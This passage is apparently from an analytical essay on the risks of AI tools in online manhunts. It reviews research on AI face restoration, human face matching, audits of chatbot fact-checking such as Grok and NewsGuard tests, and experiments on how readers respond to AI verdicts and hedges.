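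(Biometric Update's article also quotes conclusions from "the paper" that are not theirs. The words come from a separate Chinese study published the same spring, which makes two sets of evidence look like one.)

*The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition* (2024) tested tools that an ordinary person could buy. The researchers blurred 100 clear photographs, restored them with four photo-repair programs, and had three commercial face matchers compare both the blurred and restored versions with the originals. The restored pictures looked much better than the blurred ones but received lower similarity scores. One hundred evenly blurred portraits are a poor stand-in for security footage, but real footage is usually harder to restore.

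NIST's document includes an example closer to a real search. An unedited security camera picture brought up the right man's police photograph with a low score. After AI enlarged and sharpened the picture, he no longer appeared in the results. The software had changed the shape of his mouth and added detail and colour around his eyes.

*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) reports the most detailed results. Norman and Farid built line-ups of six pictures, with one of the person in a source photograph and five of the people the matcher rated most similar. The matcher passed if it ranked the right person first, so guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time. They then processed the line-up pictures with AI tools that turn a face to the front. One tool, CFR-GAN, also fills in covered parts of the face.

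| Processing of the line-up pictures | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 76.9% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| NextFace, which builds a 3D model of the head | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer to restore detail | 56.6% | 46.4% |

Norman and Farid report better results with CFR-GAN followed by CodeFormer. But the baselines they use for comparison, 82.3 and 72.3 percent, come from their earlier, smaller dataset, so it isn't clear that the combination beats leaving the pictures unaltered. They also found that, after the treatment, the matcher got 60 percent of the line-ups it had previously got right wrong.

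They then trained a second program to predict which line-ups would fail and processed only those. It correctly flagged 3,178 failures, and the treatment turned 221 of them into successes. It also flagged 292 line-ups that would have succeeded, and the treatment made 31 of those fail. The net gain was 190 correct identifications from 3,470 flagged line-ups, or about 5 percent. Even this small gain depends on a screening program that somebody asking Grok for a clearer picture doesn't have.

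Unlike in a manhunt, the right person was always among the six candidates in these line-ups, so the tests can't measure how often a processed picture leads people to an innocent person when the culprit is absent. The researchers also altered the candidates' pictures, whereas online crowds alter the suspect's.

Specialists report better results with enhancement tools built for face recognition. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that an enhancement method, tested on 3,000 people's faces, improved recognition of degraded pictures. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that beat competing ones on both recognition and image quality. It also suggests that ordinary tools do badly because developers usually tune them to raise image-quality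 scores, which can improve even when the picture loses the person's identity.

I expect specialist tools to keep improving, but they don't make AI unmasking reliable, because they start from a face the camera recorded badly rather than one it didn't record. We also can't infer much from them about a chatbot designed to produce attractive pictures.

### How a machine's verdict affects people

After a face search, somebody compares the faces and decides whether to post a name. If people were good at rejecting false matches, the ten innocent people in the example would be in little danger.

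People are not very good at matching the faces of strangers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person. They excluded 33 volunteers who failed a check with celebrity faces. One group saw only the pictures. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told that a computer or another human had made that decision. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

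| What volunteers saw | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers needed before calling two faces the same, but didn't make them worse at seeing differences between faces. For borderline pairs, the shift was about one step on the scale, enough to move a volunteer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that two strangers were the same person.

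Whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human made no difference, even though 18 percent of volunteers said they distrusted other people to identify a person and only 8 percent said they distrusted computers to do so. This counts against the idea that people find a match more persuasive because it comes from software. A Reddit user who declares that two faces match may sway onlookers just as much. But software can find the lookalike among millions of strangers, which no Reddit user could do.

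Howard and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how much human checking would help in the face-index example. Suppose a user sees ten innocent people and the culprit, all presented as matches. At the rates for pairs labelled "same person", she would accept 2.5 of the innocent people on average, and would accept the culprit 72 percent of the time. About 22 percent of the matches she accepted would be correct, up from 9 percent before her check. For a search with an unmasked face, the figure would rise from 5 to about 12 percent. Her check would remove three-quarters of the false matches, but most of the people she accepted would still be innocent.

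Even this is probably too hopeful, because the innocent people whom a strict search returns are the closest lookalikes in the index, and people also find them hard to tell apart from the person being sought. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) showed volunteers pairs of faces that four current commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without telling them the algorithms' decisions. The volunteers could catch false matches but were less likely to catch those that had passed a stricter threshold, so raising the threshold gives users fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are more convincing.

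Humans and software tend to find the same faces alike, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, which describes a comparison of algorithms with 4,000 people. A user's agreement with a software match is therefore weaker evidence than an independent witness's would be. The Notre Dame research also found that accuracy depends heavily on the viewer's race, the race of the face, and the viewer's natural ability, so some innocent people are more likely to be misidentified than others.

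Masked suspects and a race to be first are both normal in the hours after an attack, and both conditions make people rely more on the software. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision swayed people more when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports the effect of time pressure in its title, and describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

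Software can also help people. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* found that face recognition software helps people notice mismatches when these are rare, as with an occasional impostor among many honest travellers. In a face search for a suspect, most faces are mismatches and the true match is rare, so the benefit may not carry over.

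People who use an AI-made picture may also not realise that part of the face is invented. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test in which 125 people, 36 of them exceptionally good at recognising faces, tried to tell real faces from AI-made ones. The researchers had first removed pictures with obvious flaws. Without those clues, people overestimated their ability to tell the difference. Fact-checkers have been able to point to visible errors in AI-made pictures, but those errors will disappear as image generators improve.

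Users could skip the invention and compare the masked photograph directly with a candidate's face. *A Forensic Facial Examiner And Professional Team Advantage*

 
reports a test of this kind. In that work (2025), 61 forensic examiners, 39 professional teams and six algorithms each judged 20 pairs made up of a masked face and an uncovered one, and the examiners and teams came out with an advantage. Untrained users can't expect to do as well, but comparing the real photographs at least keeps invented features out of the decision.

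### Crowds that check the software

Adding more people improves face matching only to a limited extent. Howard and colleagues cite research by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs matched faces better than individuals did, but no better than the stronger partner, or less well than they would have if their errors had been independent. Howard and colleagues also cite an experiment by White and colleagues that more closely resembles a face search. Participants looked for a person among eight faces that an algorithm had picked for their similarity, and were right less than 70 percent of the time.

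In *Second Opinion*, Mohanty, Abdol-Hamid and colleagues (2019) studied "last-mile person identification", the stage at which a person has to choose from a shortlist produced by software. Crowd workers examined the candidates alongside the face-recognition results and helped to reject false matches. This is the clearest laboratory support for the view that people and AI can reduce errors together when the software proposes candidates and the crowd rules out false matches.

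The arrangement reverses the usual order of a manhunt, where users find one face that seems to fit and then look for reasons to believe it. Workers who have no stake in the answer can also reject a candidate without having to admit a mistake, unlike someone who has already posted a name. *SleuthTalk* (2026) takes a related approach to historical photographs, with private workspaces where people can discuss who a picture shows. They can drop a wrong suggestion there before any stranger acts on it, which is much harder once it has appeared on X.

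## Audits of chatbots that check breaking claims

Many people who come across an accusation online will ask a chatbot whether it is true rather than compare photographs themselves. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message that users sent to Grok in the six months after its arrival on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025, which made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check? True!* that a September 2026 revision of the paper, now called *Fact-checking using AI*, lowers the count to 1,555,275. On either count, an error rate of 5 percent would mean more than 75,000 wrong answers.

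If chatbots mostly answer such questions correctly, this habit should prevent many false accusations. Several groups have tried to measure how often the answers are correct, but they have mostly tested political claims and war footage rather than the names of suspects.

### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts on a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface did better than the Grok bot that X users call into threads, and were not significantly worse than the human fact-checkers.

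The September revision is more favourable to Grok. It uses 188 posts and three hired professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. The gap has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, but more than half of that change is because the fact-checkers agreed less with each other.

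These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If a fact-checker and a chatbot each judge yes-or-no claims correctly 80 percent of the time, and err independently, they agree on 68 percent of claims: both are right on 64 percent and both are wrong on 4 percent. A chatbot that never erred would agree with this fact-checker on 80 percent of claims. One that copied the fact-checker's verdicts would agree on every claim and still be wrong on 20 percent. Grok's accuracy could therefore be well above or below 54.5 percent.

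Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 percent, one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate across all the posts both rated was at least 6.8 percent. This minimum doesn't count posts on which both made the same mistake.

Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the first version of the paper, dated December 2025, that the bots largely agreed with Community Notes but rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that notes had labeled misleading. Some of those verdicts may be defensible. In Wack and Warren's later data, 37 percent of the notes displayed on posts that Grok had judged true objected to framing, missing context or side details without disputing the main claim.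 That defense would rarely apply to a murder accusation, where the problem is the main claim itself.

### How often chatbots hedge

Wack and Warren also give the best measurement of how often Grok hedges. They randomly sampled 10 percent of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", and used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort Grok's answers.

| Grok's verdict on the post | Share of 24,439 posts |
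|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed, partial or non-committal | 20.0% |
| Declined, deflected or could not verify | 2.1% |

Grok's hedging rate is somewhere between 2 and 22 percent, because the mixed category includes both "partly true" and "the evidence is unclear." The upper figure is probably too high, since two people who each sorted 100 of the answers used the mixed category less often than Claude did.

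Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of the posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer. Of the 167 claims the model could resolve, it rated 100 as accurate. If those ratings were right, Grok often hedged on true claims.

Thirty percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Someone asking about an accusation usually can't tell whether an unsourced answer is based on a police statement or on the same posts everybody else has read.

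Other chatbots seem to decline questions even less often. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, down from 3 percent in an earlier BBC round. Yet the journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20 percent of the answers they evaluated. The study's headline figure of 45 percent counts answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing and missing context.

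### Refusing less and repeating more

NewsGuard has repeatedly tested whether chatbots repeat false claims, debunk them or decline to answer. Its analysts choose 10 false claims that are spreading online and put each to the leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

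| Date of test | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rate's rise from 18 to 35 percent to a trade-off in which chatbots that had refused to discuss the news began searching the web and answering everything. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that developers had updated the chatbots to respond to more prompts, which made them more accurate on some questions but also more likely to spread falsehoods.

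The table shows that refusals fell by 31 percentage points over the year, while repeated falsehoods rose by 17 and debunkings by 14. Many users might accept that exchange for ordinary news questions, but it is a poor one when the question is whether a named man is a killer, because a chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't accuse anyone. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* quotes NewsGuard's reply that refusing created an "illusion of safety" but "left users in the dark". That reply is reasonable, because a user whose chatbot won't discuss an accusation has still seen it.

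The trend is less certain than the headline suggests. The rate of repeated falsehoods rose 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year, and the chatbots are very unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. NewsGuard tests ten new claims each time, so one or two persuasive hoaxes can move the average. The July figures are also evidence against a strict trade-off between refusing to answer and repeating falsehoods, since chatbots did less of both than in June.

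Results for individual chatbots need the same caution. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims 10 percent of the time, Gemini 17 percent, ChatGPT 40 percent and Perplexity 47 percent. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers, but Claude and Perplexity differed by 11.

Newer results are similar. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28 percent in January 2026 for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Grok, Gemini and Claude. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate.

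A more recent test gave better results, perhaps because it left out the malicious prompts. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions in mid-July 2026 about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

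NPR also ran the questions through search engines, which people without a chatbot would probably use. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though a search counted as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The search engines' AI summaries, like the false one Google produced in the Kirk case, did worse than the links below them.

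### One video and 312 replies

An average rate doesn't predict the answer any one user will get. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed Tel Aviv airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers Grok's 312 replies to users who asked about it. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 percent of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, sometimes citing text that wasn't in the video. Grok switched between confirming and denying the damage, occasionally within the same minute.

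This inconsistency helps anyone who wants a particular answer. If each reply independently has a 31 percent chance of wrongly confirming a claim, a user who asks three times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one confirmation to post, and one who asks five times has an 84 percent chance. An honest user could ask five times and accept the majority answer, which would be wrong about 18 percent of the time, but few people are likely to do this.

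Grok could not correct the error alone, but it began citing a volunteer's note within about a minute of the note's appearance. It cited the note 67 times to say that the video was inauthentic. Its answers improved, though some still called the video real.

Real news could also mislead Grok. When users asked about an AI-made video of collapsing buildings, it cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports of real strikes as evidence that the video was authentic. The reports were accurate but weren't about the video. Something similar could easily happen in a manhunt, where a false accusation appears alongside true details about the time, the place and the number of victims.

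In the same research, DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies about a claim that an Iranian general, Esmail Qaani, was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. The post making the claim had more than four million views. Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Since the claim was about a named person during a breaking story, this shows that Grok could give the kind of answer needed in a manhunt. It is unclear why Grok hedged so much less reliably about the airport video. Perhaps the video gave it something to describe, while for the Qaani claim it had only the post.

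### What chatbots do with a reliable source

Several of these results suggest that chatbots fail mainly because they lack a good source. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years, and asked each model to predict PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

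They scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, precision (P) is the share of claims given that rating by the model that deserved it, and recall (R) is the share of claims deserving it that received it. The score for that rating is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over all six ratings. A perfect model scores 1. One that picked ratings at random would score about 0.17 if each rating were equally common.

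Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without outside sources, so some did little better than guessing. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant material, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers gave each model the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's fact-checks, scores rose by 233 percent on average, and the best reached 0.90.

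A summary of a fact-check presumably reveals most of the answer, so this last test measured whether models could report a verdict that someone else had already reached. They could, but they had trouble finding the verdict on their own, even for claims that were years old. The six-point scale also makes the models look worse than a yes-or-no question would, because confusing "False" with "Pants on Fire" counts as a full error.

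Full Fact came closer to breaking-news conditions by asking chatbots about false claims just before it published a fact-check, and again afterwards. From February 2026, it queried ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) through their programming interfaces. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before the fact-checks appeared and six after. Five of those six repeated an earlier mistake. Every model that had misjudged a fake picture from a Ryanair flight got it right once the fact-check was out, but two Gemini models still called an AI image of Earth real.

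Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Google objected that the models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, when the articles were already online, so the test doesn't show what Gemini would have answered before they were published. OpenAI made the stronger objection that Full Fact gave the chatbots links to social media posts, not the pictures themselves.

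A specialist fact-checker who works fast can shorten the time during which chatbots have no source to cite. The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a missile hit a girls' school in Minab that day. Users soon claimed that genuine footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site, began tracing the footage within hours. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February and 147 times the next day, and that by 8 April it had cited the site 560 times in 17 languages.

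ASL19, which runs Factnameh, collected only replies that mentioned the site, so its figures measure citations rather than correct answers. They also cover only a small part of Grok's work. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) writes that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a fact-check every day. He advises strongly against relying on it for a single answer about fast-moving news, but thinks its verdicts may be more right than wrong at scale and may improve over time. Both judgements fit the audits, but accuracy at scale and later improvement do little to help someone accused in the first hour.

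### The first hours after an attack

Most audits test claims that someone has already shown to be false. NewsGuard requires a provably false claim, PolitiFact's ratings come from finished investigations, and NPR used stories up to seven months old. In a manhunt, people ask chatbots about claims that reporters haven't yet checked. Chatbots would probably do worse on these claims, and some evidence supports this.

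In the EBU study, evaluators found significant problems other than sourcing in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In NewsGuard's June 2025 test, which covered the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, chatbots repeated more falsehoods than in the July test. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, attribute this to reliable information being scarce or late. That is plausible, but August's result was worse than June's, and they did not compare the same claims with and without good sources.

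Talbot and Olson's main example also shows that waiting for the press isn't always enough. It concerns a claim that flight data showed China sending a cargo plane with military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it. Two established newspapers had repeated it too. NewsGuard settled the matter by checking flight histories and contacting the tracking company. Talbot and Olson point out that a chatbot cannot make such enquiries, which in a manhunt would include phoning an accused man to ask where he was.

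Even without evidence about the culprit, a chatbot can still find useful information. After the Kirk shooting, no available source identified the gunman, but Grok could have found that the police had not named Michael Mallinson. "The authorities have not identified anyone" is a correct and useful answer, and a search can support it. In the Bondi Beach case, the right name was already public when Grok gave the false one. These failures therefore came partly from missing sources and partly from poor use of available ones.

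There is another reason not to carry an accuracy rate over to a manhunt. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged about half the posts it ruled on to be true, and 53 percent of those about crime, law and safety. Accusations in a manhunt are right much less often, because a crowd can name many people for one crime. Suppose that a chatbot judges 80 percent of both true and false claims correctly:

| Claims put to the chatbot | Share of its "true" verdicts that are right | Share of its "false" verdicts that are right |
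|---|---|---|
| 500 true, 500 false | 80% | 80% |
| 50 true, 950 false | 17% | 99% |

In the second row, the chatbot confirms 40 correct accusations and 190 wrong ones. A reader who has learned from everyday use to expect it to be right four times in five would be badly misled by these confirmations. Its denials would almost always be right, but that takes little skill when 95 percent of the accusations are false.

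Hedging is more valuable in a manhunt than the audits' scoring reflects. NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure, so its 40 percent failure rate for June 2025 combines 38 answers that repeated no falsehood with 94 that spread one. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures, in some cases rightly. Meta AI, for example, treated a fabricated report as real and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach. A clear hedge in the first sentence would avoid that problem. No audit appears to have tested chatbots on the same names before and after the police identified a suspect, giving credit for a hedge only before.

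## Experiments on how readers respond to AI answers

A chatbot's answer can harm or help an accused person only if it changes what people believe or they pass it on. Renault and colleagues, who compared Grok's verdicts with those of human fact-checkers, also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. The comparison is loose because those studies used different claims and participants, but readers evidently pay attention to what a chatbot tells them.

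### An early experiment with ChatGPT

An older and better-known experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), had a more discouraging result. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked about half the participants whether each headline was accurate, and the rest whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's assessment under each one, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact-checks that people had written.

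The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Showing everyone ChatGPT's assessments lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

The effect of ChatGPT's assessments on belief depended on the verdict:

| ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief from the control group |
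|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | 3 | No significant change |
| True headline, unsure | 13 | No significant change |
| True headline, called false | 4 | Down 13 points |
| False headline, unsure | 2 | Up 9 points |
| False headline, called false | 18 | No significant change |

Both significant changes were in the wrong direction. The results for sharing were more mixed, since people became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled true, but also 10 points more willing to share the two false headlines on which its answer was uncertain.

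The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because its AI answers came from ChatGPT 3.5 in early 2023, without web search. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52 percent if "unsure" counts as an error. The human fact-checks were always right and also indicated whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues added the group that saw human fact-checks at reviewers' request, a year after the others, so they could not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. The gap between the two kinds of fact-check may therefore reflect accuracy more than reluctance to believe a machine.

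The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 16 points but lowered belief in false ones by only about 2. That is still worrying for manhunts, because when a crowd is accusing innocent people, what matters is lowering belief in false claims.

Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer, those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. Because people chose which answers to open, this difference doesn't show that reading the answer made them believe the headline. They may have checked headlines they already believed and then ignored the answer. People who ask Grok about an accusation they have already accepted could do the same.

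### A newer chatbot with web search

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a setup closer to how people use chatbots now. Across two studies, 705 US adults each rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that could search the web, and rated their trust again. The chatbot began its first answer about each headline with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and its verdicts were right 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the study, the version of the chatbot and the kind of headline.

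| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

This time, when the chatbot correctly called a headline false, readers trusted the headline less, which had not happened in 2023. He and colleagues suggest three reasons: their chatbot could search, their headlines were all recent, and their participants had a real conversation with the chatbot, whereas the earlier participants saw a screenshot. All three changed at once, so it isn't clear which mattered. In both experiments, the chatbot's wrong answers misled readers.

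The figures probably overstate the chatbot's influence, because nobody rated the headlines twice without using it, and some people will change a rating just because they are asked again. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received personalised replies from a chatbot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, while a control group moved 0.1 points. Simpler cues also have much less effect than a conversation. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that AI credibility cues accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in how accurate people thought headlines were.

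If the figures did carry over to manhunts, a chatbot wouldn't need to be very accurate to reduce belief in false accusations on average. Suppose it rejects a share p of them and confirms the rest. With the first study's figures, the average change in trust is −0.78p + 0.45(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is above 37 percent. With the second study's figures, the break-even point is 24 percent. But wrong confirmations and correct denials reach different people, and only those who read a wrong confirmation are likely to post the name.

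### Which chatbot gives the answer

Whether readers accept a correction from Grok seems to depend partly on their politics. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Knowing that Perplexity had written a fact-check produced no such split. On X, everyone can see when a reply is from Grok.

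People also split by party over which chatbot they ask. Those who request fact-checks from Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity's bot. When He and colleagues let participants in their second study choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 89 percent of liberals and 64 percent of conservatives picked the one that matched their own leaning.

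In their studies, a chatbot's slant made little difference to its influence. The researchers restricted each chatbot to news outlets of one political leaning and told it to argue from that side. Participants mostly noticed the slant, but when a chatbot from the opposing side denied a false headline, their trust in the headline fell about as much as when a chatbot from their own side did. Slant mattered only for some true headlines, when both the chatbot and the headline were politically distant from the reader.

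These results may differ because Grok has a public reputation, while the two experimental chatbots had none. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. This suggests that attacks on a chatbot's neutrality can weaken its corrections even if its answers stay the same. An experiment with fictional social media posts, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), had more encouraging results for AI fact-checks in general, and suggests that they may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with posts.

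This is a problem in politically charged manhunts, such as those after the Kirk and Good shootings, because the people most eager to believe an accusation may trust a chatbot least when it contradicts them. They can dismiss it as biased, as some users dismissed the Minneapolis newspaper that had the right name.

### When a hedge works

Before the police have named anyone, the best a chatbot can usually do is hedge, so it matters whether readers notice. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers that language models had given to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigned to its own answer.

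In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal confidence was thus a useful signal of when they were likely to be wrong, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

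Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence in the answers fell as the wording became less certain. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging which answers to trust.

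Participants did not get more questions right, though, because they rarely knew the answer themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. Onlookers in a manhunt don't know who did it either, so an AI answer like "I'm not sure, but it may be this man" might still leave them with only one candidate. Unlike the participants, however, onlookers don't have to choose, so those who doubt the answer can decide not to post.

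The exact words matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |

The answers were to trivia questions, and every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Still, the gap between the first row and the others is very large. People relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", even though it expresses doubt. If a chatbot calls someone the "most likely" suspect, many readers will probably take that as an identification, despite the hedge.

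More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on relations.

The two headline experiments found conflicting effects of uncertain AI answers on belief in false claims. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, "Unsure" answers increased belief, but this result rests on only two headlines, so it may be a fluke. In the studies by He and colleagues, "Unverifiable" answers reduced trust in false headlines 63 to 78 percent as much as correct denials did, although the effects of inconclusive answers were not always statistically significant.

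If it isn't, the wording could explain it. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with "It is possible that..." followed by an admission that it had no information. A reader could easily take the opening as partial confirmation. An answer that starts with "Unverifiable" is less likely to be read that way.

Participants may also have learned from the pattern of verdicts. ChatGPT gave uncertain verdicts on 65 percent of the true headlines but only 10 percent of the false ones. Anyone who noticed this would have been right to believe the headlines with uncertain verdicts, since 13 of those 15 were true. He and colleagues mention a related problem from research on warning labels, the implied truth effect, in which people believe a false story because it lacks the warning that other stories carry. In a manhunt, a chatbot that firmly rejects nine false names but gives an uncertain answer about a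 tenth could make the tenth man look guilty.

In the first hours of a manhunt, a cautious chatbot would hedge about every person named, guilty or innocent, so its hedging would give a reader who was already 80 percent sure of a man's guilt no logical reason to become less sure. To change that reader's mind, the chatbot has to add information, such as that the police have not named anyone.

### Correcting someone through Grok

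Chatbots could also help by making people more willing to correct others. Corrections were scarce in Boston, and one reason to stay quiet is that strangers may attack anyone who defends a supposed killer. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, sampled 100 replies that disputed false claims, 50 in the user's own words and 50 invoking Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the replies in users' own words had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the Grok replies had. One of the five topics was the claim that mass shootings were staged, on which seven of the ten replies in users' own words were attacked and none of the ten Grok replies were.

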